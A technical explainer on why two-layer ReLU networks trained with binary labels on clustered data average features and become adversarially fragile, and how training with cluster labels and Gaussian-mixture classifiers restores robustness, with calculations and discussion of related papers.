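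Li and colleagues' attack lowers the projections onto the positive centres and raises those onto the negative ones by more than necessary. With equal classes, it changes every neuron's response by about 2λ. At λ = 1.7, the positive neurons go from 1.7 to −1.7 and switch off, while the negative neurons go from about 0 to 3.4, so the network's output changes from 1.7 to −3.4. A perturbation of √(d/k), or 17.5, is enough for a tie, since it brings the neurons of both classes to about 0.85.

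The small negative coefficients from the previous calculation don't change the length of this attack. At a positive centre they make the negative neurons' pre-activations slightly negative, so those neurons still output zero and the network's output stays at about λ. The gap between the positive and the negative responses is a few per cent wider, but the perturbation closes it faster by the same percentage.

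That cancellation is exact when all the coefficients within each class are equal. In this idealised trained network, let r be the size of the opposite-class coefficients relative to λ, and suppose the attacker changes all ten projections by s. The positive response is λ(√d − 5s − 5rs)/√d, and the negative response is λ(−r√d + 5rs + 5s)/√d. They are equal when (1 + r)√d = 10(1 + r)s, so s is √d/10 for any r, as in the averaged network.

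The number λ also cancels, so training for longer doesn't lengthen the attack.

### What a result at finite times adds

The KKT results describe only the limit of infinitely long training. Li (2024) also pointed out this weakness in *Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, a talk about the work on feature averaging.

The network has no long robust stage in the theorem's window, though the limit alone wouldn't rule one out. The equation for λ suggests that there isn't one earlier either. Within the first ten steps of the simulation, all five own-class coefficients are growing at nearly the same rate, so the network already resembles the averaged one. Between step 10 and step 1,000,000, the average loss would fall from 0.56 to 0.000016, while the length of the attack would stay near 17.5. Stopping training early would therefore hardly make this network more robust.

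The equation also shows why convergence to a KKT point is slow. In the earlier example of clusters with 110 and 100 examples, the gap between their coefficients soon settles near ln 1.1, or about 0.1, because at that gap the smaller cluster's larger gradient weights make up for its fewer examples. From then on the gap hardly changes while the coefficients grow like ln t, so the relative difference falls from 5% at step 100 to 2.4% at step 1,000 and 0.9% at step 1,000,000. The direction of the weights therefore approaches its limit extremely slowly, but the weights average the features almost from the start, and the remaining correction is only a few per cent.

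The theorem also gives the weight vector of each neuron, whereas the result of Frei and colleagues determines only the totals over all the neurons in a class.

The theorem bounds the absolute error in the weights. Part of this error is proportional to λ, which grows with the logarithm of time, so after about e^√k steps, the upper end of the window, the bound is too large to support the conclusion. The error relative to λ would still be small, and the network's behaviour doesn't change at that point. Extending the result to infinite time requires the KKT theorems, which make different assumptions.

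### Why the binary loss never separates the clusters

Suppose that after the first step one positive neuron responds a little more to cats than to frogs, and another does the reverse. Training doesn't enlarge these differences, so the neurons don't specialise. As in the alignment phase, each example changes all the positive neurons that are active on it by the same amount, however strongly each responds, because the weight g_i depends on the output of the whole network, not on how much a particular neuron contributed to it. A cat therefore changes both neurons equally. The first neuron keeps its small lead on cats, but the lead matters less and less as the responses to all the clusters increase.

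Reducing either neuron's response to one of the clusters also wouldn't lower the loss, because on every animal, a larger response from any positive neuron raises the output and lowers the loss. If the second neuron already produces a high output on frogs, the frogs' weight in the gradient falls for both neurons, but it never becomes negative. Only examples of the other class can push a neuron away from a cluster. The labels distinguish cats from trucks, but they contain no information that would distinguish cats from frogs.

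The clusters' margins could have provided an indirect signal if one cluster had lagged far behind the others and some neurons had turned towards it. The balancing prevents this too, because all the neurons of a class increase their response to a lagging cluster together, so that cluster catches up.

The loss wouldn't necessarily move a network away from separate clusters if training had started there. Suppose the simulation started from the per-cluster network, scaled so that each neuron has a response of 17 to its own centre and a bias of −8.5. With five neurons per class and the factor 1/m, every margin is about 1.7, the same as in the averaged network after 100 steps, so the two networks have nearly the same loss. At the centre of any other cluster, each neuron is 8.5 below its threshold, and the noise changes its response by only about 0.3, so it is inactive on all the other clusters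 and gets no gradient from them.

Each neuron would then go on growing towards its own centre. The effect of the noise would grow with it, and eventually an example from another cluster would activate the neuron. But the growth is logarithmic, and by a rough estimate it would take more than a trillion steps for this to happen. For any practical length of training the network would stay robust, even though the KKT conditions exclude it as a final state. Gradient descent from small random weights doesn't reach this network, because every neuron becomes active on its whole class within a few steps, and nothing in the binary loss later switches it off on some of the clusters.

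## How far the result reaches beyond its assumptions

The theorem of Li and colleagues applies in the limit where the number of clusters grows, and the dimension and training set grow much faster. It doesn't directly cover ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. For problems of that size, the evidence comes from rough calculations like those in the previous sections, simulations, and a few tests on image features.

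### Orders of magnitude and actual sizes

The theorem assumes that the dimension d is at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training examples n is at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. If the unspecified constant factors are 1, ten clusters require ten billion dimensions and ten million training examples. The simulation's 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples would be enough for only two clusters.

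Li and colleagues note that these conditions may not be the tightest, and averaging probably occurs under much weaker ones. By the earlier estimates, interference from other clusters is about 4% in the simulation and memorised noise is about 10%. These shares scale like √(k/d) and √(k/n), so both stay small as long as d and n are about a hundred times larger than k.

The theorem's conclusion also contains constants. An attack length "of order √(d/k)" is C√(d/k), where C stays fixed as k and d grow. For balanced classes, the proof has C = 4. The same paper guarantees a radius of √d/10 for its more robust alternative, a network trained on cluster labels. The attack is shorter than this radius only if k exceeds 1,600, and with that many clusters k¹⁰ is about 10³².

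| Radius to compare with | Clusters needed with the proof's attack, 4√(d/k) | Clusters needed with the exact attack, √(d/k) |
|---|---|---|
| √(d/2), the limit for any classifier | more than 32 | more than 2 |
| √d/3, guaranteed for the hand-built per-cluster network | more than 144 | more than 9 |
| √d/10, guaranteed for the network trained on cluster labels | more than 1,600 | more than 100 |

The factor of 4 is larger than necessary, since the exact attack is a quarter as long. The √d/10 is also conservative, partly because the proof's bound on the length of each weight vector is twice the actual length.

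So 1,600 clusters is only where these two bounds separate, not a point where the networks themselves change. The asymptotic claim is only that the gap between the two radii grows like √k, whatever the constants are. The exact calculation for the averaged network already gave a factor of 2.2 at ten clusters.

That calculation applies to a trained network only if the network is close to the averaged one, which the proof can't guarantee at this size. The proof bounds the ratio between any two own-class coefficients by 1 + 204ε, where 1 + ε must be at least as large as the ratio between two cluster sizes. For clusters of 110 and 100 examples, ε is at least 0.1, so the bound allows one coefficient to be 21 times the other. The earlier estimate of the actual difference was 5%.

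### Varying the simulation

Li and colleagues varied six quantities in their simulation, one at a time, and measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron and each cluster centre. In a perfectly averaged network with five clusters per class, this cosine is 1/√5, about 0.45, for every centre of the neuron's own class and 0 for every other centre.

| Quantity | Values | Does averaging survive? |
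|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000; 10,000; 50,000 | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.0001; 0.001; 0.01 | Only if the rate is small, according to Li and colleagues |
| Initial scale σ | 0.00001; 0.0001; 0.001 | Only if the scale is small |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.5; 1; 2 | Yes |
| Cosine between centres | 0.00001; 0.001; 0.009 | Yes |
| Relative length of the shortest and longest centre | 1 and 1; 0.8 and 1.2; 0.6 and 1.4 | Yes |

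The sample-size runs are the most informative because averaging could otherwise be explained by too little data. With 50,000 examples, each cluster has about 5,000, which is more than the number of dimensions, and the neurons still average the features. More data should bring the neurons closer to the class average, since the memorised noise falls from 10% to about 1.4% of the cluster part.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the noise vector is twice as long as the cluster centre. A typical input is then about 9 standard deviations from the averaged network's decision boundary instead of 17.5, so clean accuracy is still nearly perfect.

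When cluster centres differ in length, some clusters are easier to attack than others. If a neuron is equally aligned with all the centres of its class, the shortest attack at a centre of length r√d has length r√(d/k), which is 10.5 for r = 0.6 and 24.5 for r = 1.4. A single robust radius for the whole dataset would mostly reflect the clusters with the shortest centres.

The test of non-orthogonal centres is weak because its centres are closer to orthogonal than randomly chosen ones would be. Their cosine of 0.009 corresponds to an angle of 89.5°, while two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in magnitude. If all pairs of centres had the same cosine β and the network still averaged, the size of the attack that fools it and the robustness limit for any classifier would both shrink by a factor of √(1 − β), so the ratio between them would stay the same.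 But these runs don't show whether training would still lead to averaging at a larger β.

Li and colleagues conclude from the learning-rate runs that averaging requires a small rate. By the earlier estimates, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the first update ten times larger for every cluster, which should make the random initial weights matter less, and the margins would still grow by only about 0.3 per step at first. Neither effect explains why averaging would fail at 0.01, so if it does, the cause must be something the estimates leave out.

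All of these runs use ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and five neurons per class. They show that averaging doesn't depend on the exact data model, but they don't test the prediction that the robust radius shrinks like 1/√k.

### Large initial weights cause a different weakness

The dependence on the initial scale agrees with the earlier estimate that a neuron is roughly 38° from its class average at σ = 0.001. Even if a larger initial scale prevented averaging, it might not make the network more robust, because the random part of the weights is itself a weakness, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

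When the training data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, gradient steps change only the part of a weight vector inside the subspace. The perpendicular part keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts. Its inner product with every training input is zero, so it has no effect on the network's output on the training data, but an attacker can use it by moving an input out of the subspace.

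Melamed and colleagues prove that a network trained on inputs from a subspace is fragile to perturbations out of that subspace when its initial weights have a standard variance of 1/d, where d is the input dimension. If a fixed share of the dimensions lies outside the subspace and a fixed share of the neurons is active, moving an input in the worst outward direction changes the output at a rate that doesn't shrink as d grows. The outputs at the training points with the smallest margin are at most of order ln²d, because training practically stops once the margins are that large. The attack is therefore much shorter than the inputs, which have length of order √d. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, though the necessary length differs. The proof that the attack succeeds requires the number of dimensions outside the subspace to be much larger than the number of neurons.

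Noise makes the clustered data fill all d dimensions, but a finite training set may not span them. In the simulation, 1,000 examples span at most 1,000 dimensions, so the weights receive no gradient in at least 2,072 of the 3,072 dimensions. Suppose five neurons are active on a training example, each with an output weight of 1/5. The random parts of their weights together change the output by about 20σ per unit of movement in the worst direction outside the span. If the output is 1.7, a perturbation of length about 0.08/σ cancels it.

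| Initial scale σ | Estimated attack outside the span of the training data |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 (the simulation) | 8,000 |
| 0.001 | 80 |
| 0.005 | 17 |
| 0.018 (variance 1/d) | 5 |

The attack on the averaged network has length 17.5. Above σ ≈ 0.005, an attack on the random part can be shorter, and at the standard scale it can be less than a third as long. This is only a linear estimate, but the differences between the scales are large.

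In the slides for the ICLR presentation of the theorem, Li and colleagues use this standard scale and state a looser version, with an initial variance of 1/d, a learning rate of order 1/d, and own-class coefficients that differ by at most a constant factor. This version is enough to show that the learned part of the weights is fragile at a radius of order √(d/k). But at this scale each weight vector starts with a length of about 1, more than ten times the length of the part learned in the simulation's 100 steps. The looser version therefore, unlike the published theorem, doesn't imply that the whole weight vector points at the class average.

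Melamed and colleagues offer two remedies. The first reduces the standard deviation of the initial weights to about 1/d, which lengthens the outward attack to order √d. The second penalizes the squared length of the weights, which shrinks their untrained part by the same factor at every step. At d = 3,072, their bound requires the product of learning rate, penalty strength and number of steps to reach about 4.4.

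Neither remedy addresses feature averaging, because the attack on the averaged network moves along the cluster centres and so stays close to the span of the data. Melamed and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network more robust to unrestricted PGD attacks and to those outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks inside the subspace.

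Min and Vidal also found that large initial weights lead to adversarial examples on clustered data, even with the modified activation that otherwise makes the network robust. This is a good reason to choose small initial weights when training on such data, but with an ordinary ReLU, small initial weights lead to feature averaging.

### When an average becomes a stable solution

The angle test of Li and colleagues covers only very small correlations. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, studied larger correlations in a related problem. Their inputs are Gaussian noise without clusters. The target is a sum of k terms σ*(v_j·x), where the unit vectors v_j act as the features and σ* is a fixed function. Each neuron has a weight vector w of length 1, which training moves to increase the correlation between the neuron's output and the target.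 The neurons don't influence each other, so following one is enough.

The outcome depends on the shape of σ*. If σ* is a Hermite polynomial of degree p, from a standard family of polynomials for Gaussian inputs, the correlation is proportional to Σ_j (v_j·w)^p. When the features are orthogonal, this sum is 1 for a neuron that points at one feature and k·(1/√k)^p for a neuron that points at the average of all k. With ten features, the sum for the average is 3.2 at p = 1, 1.0 at p = 2 and 0.32 at p = 3.

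For p ≥ 3, a single feature is therefore better than the average. Şimşek and colleagues prove that a neuron converges to the nearest feature if it starts with a positive inner product with every feature. The average is then a saddle point, so a neuron pointing exactly at it would stay there, but any lean towards one feature would grow. With k features, slightly more than k ln k neurons (about 23 for k = 10) are enough to find every feature with high probability when k is large.

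This changes when the features resemble each other. If every pair has the same cosine β, the average turns from a saddle point into a local minimum of the loss at

β = (p − 2)/(k + p − 2)

For ten features, the threshold cosine is 0.09 at p = 3 and 0.17 at p = 4. For 100 features, it is only about 0.01 and 0.02. In simulations with two features, neurons began to converge to the average at a cosine close to this threshold.

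The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, because its linear part corresponds to p = 1. But with ReLUs in both the network and the target, and ten orthogonal features, a neuron's correlation with the target is 2.46 when it points at the average of the features and 1.93 when it points at a single feature. The ReLU therefore favours the average, as in the classification problem, even when the features are uncorrelated.

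The threshold matters more for other activation functions, which can separate orthogonal features but may go back to averaging when the cosines reach about 1/k. For clustered data this is only an analogy, because in the setting of Şimşek and colleagues all the features belong to one sum, with no opposing class, and the correlation loss is simpler than the logistic loss. They also find that squared error makes neurons repel each other, which helps the network find a feature that no neuron started near. Still, the orthogonality assumption may matter much more for methods that avoid averaging than for the averaging result itself.

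### More layers, tanh and a linear classifier

The theorem covers only two-layer ReLU networks. Min and Vidal (2025) compared several classifiers on data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. On the √d scale, the averaged network fails against perturbations of radius 10, and the limit for any classifier is 31.6. A two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons and small initial weights was far from robust, as were a four-layer ReLU network, a two-layer network with the smooth activation tanh, and logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. Only the two-layer network with their modified activation, pReLU, came close to the limit.

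Logistic regression fails because no linear classifier can do well on these data. No flat boundary can be more than 10.2 away from every one of the 20 centres. The best direction for a linear classifier is roughly the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, which is also the direction of the attack on the averaged network. The two-layer ReLU network could represent a much more robust classifier, but after training it is hardly more robust than the linear one.

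The tanh network probably fails for a similar reason. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so a network with small first-layer weights behaves almost like a linear classifier. Replacing the ReLU with a different nonlinear function is therefore not enough to make the network robust.

There is no comparable calculation for the four-layer network. The experiment with that network shows that extra layers don't automatically make a network robust on these data. It doesn't show that the deeper network averages features, because a network can be fragile for other reasons and the experiment didn't measure where the neurons point. It also tested only one architecture, on data whose clusters are already well separated in the input, where extra layers can add little.

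### Averaging on top of image features

In photographs, the clusters are usually not visible in the raw pixels, but the later layers of a trained image network often separate them. Li and colleagues therefore tested averaging on the output of such layers. They merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into one class (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and the last five into another (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries). The split is arbitrary, so the members of each merged class have little in common apart from the label, much as in the theoretical model.

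For the first test, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, called the head, with 30 hidden neurons and a fixed second layer, and trained only the head. They used the average feature vector of each original class as its cluster centre. When they merged the ten classes into two groups of five and trained the head to tell the groups apart, the neurons had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of their own group and lower cosines with the other five. When they trained the head on all ten classes, the neurons instead separated the centres.

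The second test used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Its outputs for images from the same CIFAR-10 class are much more similar than its outputs for images from different classes. This makes clusters plausible, but it is a weaker condition than orthogonal centres. The head had 1,000 hidden neurons, and Li and colleagues again report feature averaging after training on two classes.

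The CLIP result is less convincing because the weight measurement can't distinguish neurons that each average the features from neurons that each learn only one. The experiment compares the two-class head with the ten-class one by dividing the neurons of each merged class into five equal groups and averaging the weight vectors within each group. With 500 neurons per class, each group contains 100. If every neuron pointed at just one centre, chosen at random from the five in its class, about 20 neurons in each group would point at each centre. The group's average would then have a cosine of roughly 0.45 with all five centres, as it would if every neuron had averaged the features.

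This problem is smaller in the ResNet-18 test because its groups contain only three neurons. If each neuron pointed at a single centre, a group could cover at most three of the five centres, and its cosines would be clearly unequal. The nearly equal cosines are therefore good evidence that the individual neurons combine several features. The synthetic simulation avoids the problem because it has only five neurons per class and needs no grouping.

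These tests show that a two-layer head can average features that are already separate when they reach it. They don't show how the layers below would behave if they were also trained on two classes. The ResNet-18 had already been trained on CIFAR-10, normally a ten-class task, so much of the separation in its features probably comes from labels that weren't used to train the head. CLIP was trained on captions instead of those ten labels, but captions often name the object in the picture, which is similar information. A network trained on two labels from the start might not form ten clusters, and its last layers would then have no separate features to average.

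It is also unknown how much the averaging in the head contributes to fragility in the original images. The calculated attack moves a feature vector along all ten centres at once, but an attacker can change only pixels. A tiny pixel change might produce this movement, or no similar image might. That depends on the layers below the head, and the cosines in the head contain no information about them.

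Li and colleagues conjecture that averaging takes more complicated forms in real networks. For example, a network might merge many local, meaningful features of an image into a single feature that predicts the label well but is easy to disturb. Testing this would require identifying such features inside a network trained from scratch, where no class averages are available in advance to use as cluster centres.

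## Training with cluster labels

Binary labels put cats and frogs in the same class, "animal", so the loss never pushes that class's neurons apart. Li and colleagues instead label every training example with its cluster, train a network to predict the cluster, and convert its prediction to "positive" or "negative" only after training. With these labels, gradient descent on the clustered data reaches a per-cluster network, whose robust radius doesn't shrink as the number of clusters grows.

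### The k-class network and Theorem 4.7

The new network has k outputs, one for each cluster, and each output has its own group of h neurons:

f_j(x) = (1/h) Σ_{r=1}^{h} ReLU(w_{j,r}·x)

The group size h is a constant, and the neurons have no biases. The outputs f_j are the network's logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities p_j = e^(f_j) / Σ_i e^(f_i). For an example from cluster c, the loss is the cross-entropy −ln p_c, which is close to zero when the network gives the right cluster a probability near 1. The binary answer compares the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones:

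F(x) = Σ_{j∈J₊} p_j(x) − Σ_{l∈J₋} p_l(x)

Theorem 4.7 makes the same assumptions about the data, the learning rate and the initial weights as the averaging theorem. It covers every number of steps from about k⁸/η to about e^√k, and it has three conclusions:

1. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect, with the same kind of bound as before.
2. There is a single number λ, at least of order ln k, such that every weight vector in group j is close to λμ_j/d. The distance between the two is vanishingly small compared with 1/√d.
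3. Robust accuracy is nearly perfect at a radius of order √d. The proof gives √d/10.

The range of steps is even less practical than in the averaging theorem. The permitted learning rate is so small that, with all hidden constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored, the range is empty for fewer than about 100,000 clusters.

### Why the loss now separates the clusters

For an example from cluster c, the cross-entropy loss pushes the logit f_c up with a weight of 1 − p_c and every other logit f_j down with a weight of p_j. The network's initial weights are tiny, so all the probabilities start near 1/k. For k = 10, a cat initially pulls on the active cat neurons with a weight of 0.9 and pushes the active frog neurons away with a weight of 0.1. Under binary labels, the same cat pulls on all the active "animal" neurons with a weight of ½.

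With the settings of the earlier simulation and one neuron per cluster, if half of each cluster activates the cat neuron at the start, the first step raises its response to cats by about 0.14 and lowers its response to every other cluster by about 0.015. Most frogs, horses and trucks then no longer activate it, so they stop affecting its weights. This now happens to all the other clusters, rather than only those of the opposite class as with the binary loss, and almost every line of the proof still applies.

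The neuron's response λ to its own centre keeps growing. The other logits stay near zero, so the probability of the right cluster is about e^λ/(e^λ + k − 1), and in continuous time

dλ/dt = (ηd/(hk)) · (k − 1)/(k − 1 + e^λ)

which integrates to

λ + (e^λ − 1)/(k − 1) = (ηd/(hk))·t

After 100 steps, λ is about 5.4, and the network gives the right cluster a probability of 96%.

Clusters that lag catch up more slowly than under the binary loss. While λ is small, a lag of Δ in the logit raises an example's gradient weight only by a factor of about 1 + Δ/k, since most of the denominator comes from the other k − 1 clusters. The proof's bound on the gap between two clusters grows accordingly, from 63ε to 33k²ε. But an uneven pace does less harm here, because it makes some weight vectors longer than others without mixing the clusters.

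Part of the separation comes from the architecture. The second layer is fixed before training so that each group of neurons feeds only one output. The theorem doesn't cover a network that also has to learn this assignment.

### How the softmax replaces a threshold

Without a threshold, per-cluster weights let an attacker add up many small contributions. In this network, the softmax prevents this when λ is large enough.

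The sign of F depends only on the difference between the sum of e^(f_j) over the positive clusters and the same sum over the negative ones. If an input comes from a positive cluster and that cluster's logit exceeds every negative logit by more than ln k, each negative cluster contributes less than 1/k of what the input's cluster contributes. There are fewer than k negative clusters, so together they can't outweigh it.

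In the proof of the radius √d/10, each weight vector has length at most 2λ/√d, so a perturbation of length √d/10 changes a response by at most λ/5. The correct logit stays above 3λ/4, and the wrong ones rise at most slightly above λ/5. The gap exceeds ln k if λ is at least 2 ln k, and the proof requires at least k⁸/η training steps to guarantee a λ this large. With k = 10 and the simulation's learning rate, that minimum is 10¹¹ steps, although about 50 are enough according to the equation for λ.

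At d = 3,072, the guaranteed radius is 5.5, but the actual radius is much larger. The table gives the length of the shortest attack at the centre of a positive cluster for a network whose weight vectors are exactly λμ_j/d, with five clusters per class.

| Steps | λ | Length of the shortest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 28 |
| 9 | 2 | 32 |
| 17 | 3 | 35 |
| 32 | 4 | 37 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 39 |

When λ is close to zero, the attack has length 22.6, the same as for the plain sum of per-cluster neurons. By step 100, its length is almost 39.2, the limit for any classifier. Longer training therefore makes this network more robust, whereas the attack length for the averaged network stays at 17.5 however long training lasts. The weight vectors point in the right directions almost from the start, so they only have to grow longer until the softmax depends almost entirely on the largest logit.

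### A k-class network that is still fragile

One might think that cluster labels force the network to be robust, since it can't predict the cluster without distinguishing the centres. Proposition 4.8 of Li and colleagues rules this out with a counterexample. It uses one neuron per cluster and adds the sum of all the centres in the class to each weight vector:

f_j(x) = ReLU((μ_j + Σ_{l∈J_s} μ_l)·x), where J_s is the class of cluster j

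At the centre of cluster j, the logit for cluster j is 2d, the logits for the other clusters in its class are d, and those for the opposite class are zero. With d = 3,072, the correct logit exceeds every other by at least 3,072, so the softmax gives cluster j a probability within 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of 1. The loss is practically zero and the clean accuracy nearly perfect. Yet the network fails under adversarial perturbations of radius of order √(d/k), because every neuron still responds to all the centres of its class.

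The proof uses an attack of length 6√(d/k) for balanced classes. With ten clusters that is 105, longer than the input. The shortest attack has length 2√d/√(k + 6), which is 27.7 for k = 10 and 10.8 for k = 100. With ten clusters, the counterexample is less robust than it could be, but more robust than the averaged network. Adding the class sum ten times instead of once makes it less robust. The correct logit still exceeds the next largest by d, but the shortest attack falls to 18.9 for k = 10, close to the averaged network's 17.5.

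Gradient descent from small random weights doesn't end up there, perhaps because those weight vectors are longer than they need to be. In the counterexample with k = 10, each has a squared length of 8d. Using the centres μ_j as weights gives the right cluster the same lead with a squared length of only d. A ReLU output can't be negative, so the right logit must supply the whole lead of d, and the centre is the shortest vector that does this.

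Training's tendency towards small weights favours averaging under binary labels, but separate centres under cluster labels. The remedy depends on both the cluster labels and this tendency. A network that started at the counterexample would hardly move, since its gradient there is almost zero.

### Weights under ten-class training

Li and colleagues checked the second conclusion of the theorem by measuring the cosines between weight vectors and cluster centres. On the synthetic data, training on ten labels produced a nearly diagonal matrix of cosines, in which each weight vector had a high cosine with its own centre and low cosines with the other nine. Two-class training on the same data produced two blocks of nearly equal cosines.

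They found the same contrast in the two-layer heads on frozen ResNet-18 and CLIP features. The grouping of neurons made the two-class CLIP result hard to interpret, but it isn't a problem in the ten-class head, because the architecture assigns each neuron to an output. A nearly diagonal matrix is therefore good evidence that each output relies mainly on its own class's centre.

### Two-class and ten-class networks under attack

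To compare robustness, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks, one with labels for the two merged classes and the other with labels for all ten original classes. They then reduced the ten-class network to a binary classifier and attacked both networks with PGD.

| Data | Network | Binary task | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | Two-layer ReLU network | Five clusters against five | Euclidean |
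| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | Odd against even digits | Euclidean and maximum norm |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | First five classes against last five | Euclidean and maximum norm |

The maximum norm limits the change to any single coordinate rather than the total length of the perturbation. In every comparison, the ten-class network kept a higher robust accuracy as the attacks became larger. The Euclidean attack radii go up to 60 on the synthetic data, well beyond what any classifier could withstand, but only up to 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

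The image results are useful because the networks were not set up to suit the theory. Every layer was trained on the chosen labels, with no frozen features that already separated the ten classes. However, the results are stronger evidence that detailed labels help than they are for the proposed reason.

The theorem combines the ten outputs by adding probabilities, but the experiments add the five positive logits and subtract the five negative ones, which Li and colleagues do for a fair comparison. On the synthetic data, this gives a plain sum of per-cluster ReLUs, without the softmax that replaces the threshold. By the earlier calculation, the robust radius should then rise only from 17.5 to 22.6, while adding probabilities would raise it to about 39 with the same trained weights. The experiment therefore probably understates what cluster labels can achieve on these data.

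The difference matters even more for the ResNet-18. Its standard final layer is linear, so the combined logits are a single linear function of the last features. That function's weight vector is the sum of the five positive class vectors minus the sum of the five negative ones. Adding the logits merges any clusters the final layer kept apart, so any gain in robustness must come from better features in the layers below or from a better direction in feature space.

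One practical advantage of adding logits is that they still change with the input when the network is very confident. Softmax probabilities barely change in that case, so their gradient is close to zero and a PGD attack has little to follow.

The measured robust accuracies are upper estimates. Attacks adapted to a particular defence have often defeated methods that first appeared robust, as Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Cluster labels weren't designed to hide gradients, so a large overestimate is less likely. But the two networks in a pair have different losses and output scales, so the same attack may work less well on one than on the other.

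Ten labels also carry more information than two (about 3.3 bits per example instead of 1), but on the synthetic data this is a weak explanation for the ten-class network's greater robustness. Two inputs from the same cluster are about 78 apart, and two from different clusters about 111, each give or take about 1, so a simple grouping of the inputs would recover the cluster labels from the inputs alone. The training set already contains this information, but training with the binary loss doesn't use it. Adding more binary-labelled examples didn't stop the averaging either.

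The objection is unresolved for photographs, whose classes don't form such clear groups in the pixels. A useful control would be to split each merged class into five random groups and train on those ten labels. If that network were as robust as the one trained on the real classes, the number of labels would matter more than the clusters.

### Other tests of detailed labels

The idea that detailed labels improve robustness is older than the theory of feature averaging. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and synthetic data, and found higher robust accuracy with subclass labels than with broader ones. They expected this because a network that has to distinguish dog breeds should learn features that a network trained only on the label "dog" could do without.

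Sanyal and colleagues also constructed two-dimensional data that a straight line separates, although a more complicated boundary is more robust. The points lie in small discs around positions on a grid, and the true label depends on whether the sum of the two grid coordinates is odd or even. Every line that fits the training data is open to attack at a radius where a classifier that uses the odd-even rule makes no errors. The guaranteed error under attack is small, at least 0.05% of the examples, but like the clustered data, this data has a simple accurate rule and a more robust one that follows the individual groups.

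More recent studies of label detail measure other kinds of performance. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) examines robustness to changes in the data that no attacker has chosen, such as a different source of photographs. It reports that merging the labels used in pre-training generally makes a network less robust to such changes. With ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the full 1,000 classes gave the best result, but five broad classes were still better than no pre-training.

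*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proposes a mechanism different from feature averaging. A network trained on "cat" and "dog" can reach a low loss by using the features common to most cats, so it may never learn the rarer ones it needs to classify a close-up of fur. Within a single breed, those rarer features are as common as the others, and breed labels make them easy to learn. In the clustered data, by contrast, binary training learns all the centres equally well but merges them. Either mechanism could contribute to the results on photographs, and comparing robust accuracies can't distinguish between them.

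Detailed labels can also make training harder. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) compares networks on two broad classes with four subclasses each, and finds that subclass labels raise clean accuracy only when the dataset is small. On larger datasets, the network trained on subclasses is less accurate even on its own training examples, probably because the harder task slows the optimisation. Networks with more parameters benefit more from the detailed labels. This loss of accuracy does not arise in the theorem's setting, where the clusters are so well separated that networks trained with either kind of label classify clean data almost perfectly.

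### Labels for parts, and who provides them

Li and colleagues see further support in part-based models, which recognise an object's parts and infer the object from them. Chawin Sitawarin and co-authors (2022) found that such models resist attacks better. Xiao Li and co-authors (2024) extended the approach with PartImageNet++, a dataset with detailed part annotations. In both cases, richer annotation improved robustness without additional images.

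Object parts are only loosely analogous to clusters. An input belongs to only one cluster, whereas a dog's head, legs and tail usually appear together. Part labels also give the location of each part in the image, which cluster labels don't. The part-based results therefore support the general claim that richer supervision helps, but provide little evidence about whether averaging was the original problem.

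In their conference slides, Li and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring detailed labels to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. Adversarial training is slow, and people resist small perturbations without it. People also learn from information that is much more detailed and structured than a binary label. The researchers suggest that language models that also process images could now provide such labels at scale. For a real dataset, however, someone first has to decide which subclasses matter. Labels that don't match the clusters could group several of them together, and training could then average their features.

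### A guarantee from Gaussian clusters

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use the cluster structure without training a head by gradient descent. They take a pretrained image encoder, compute the mean and covariance of its features for each class, and assign a new image to the class whose Gaussian distribution best fits its features. This classifier has no neurons that could move towards a common average.

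It also comes with a formula for a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the answer. When all the covariances and class frequencies are equal, this radius is the difference between the squared distances to the two nearest means, divided by twice the distance between those means. For the clustered data with one Gaussian per cluster, the radius at a cluster centre is 2d/(2√(2d)) = √(d/2), which is exactly the limit for any classifier.

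Features of real images follow such a mixture only approximately. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true feature distribution is from the fitted mixture, is at most ε, the certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 would lower it by up to ten percentage points. An attacker also changes pixels rather than features, and the encoder can turn a small change in the pixels into a larger one in the features, so the certified radius shrinks accordingly.

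On CIFAR-10, the method has a clean accuracy of 90.1%. Its certified accuracy is 84.5% at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 45.7%, well below the 67.0% of a method that first cleans images with a diffusion model. However, it takes under 3 minutes per image, while the diffusion method takes 36.

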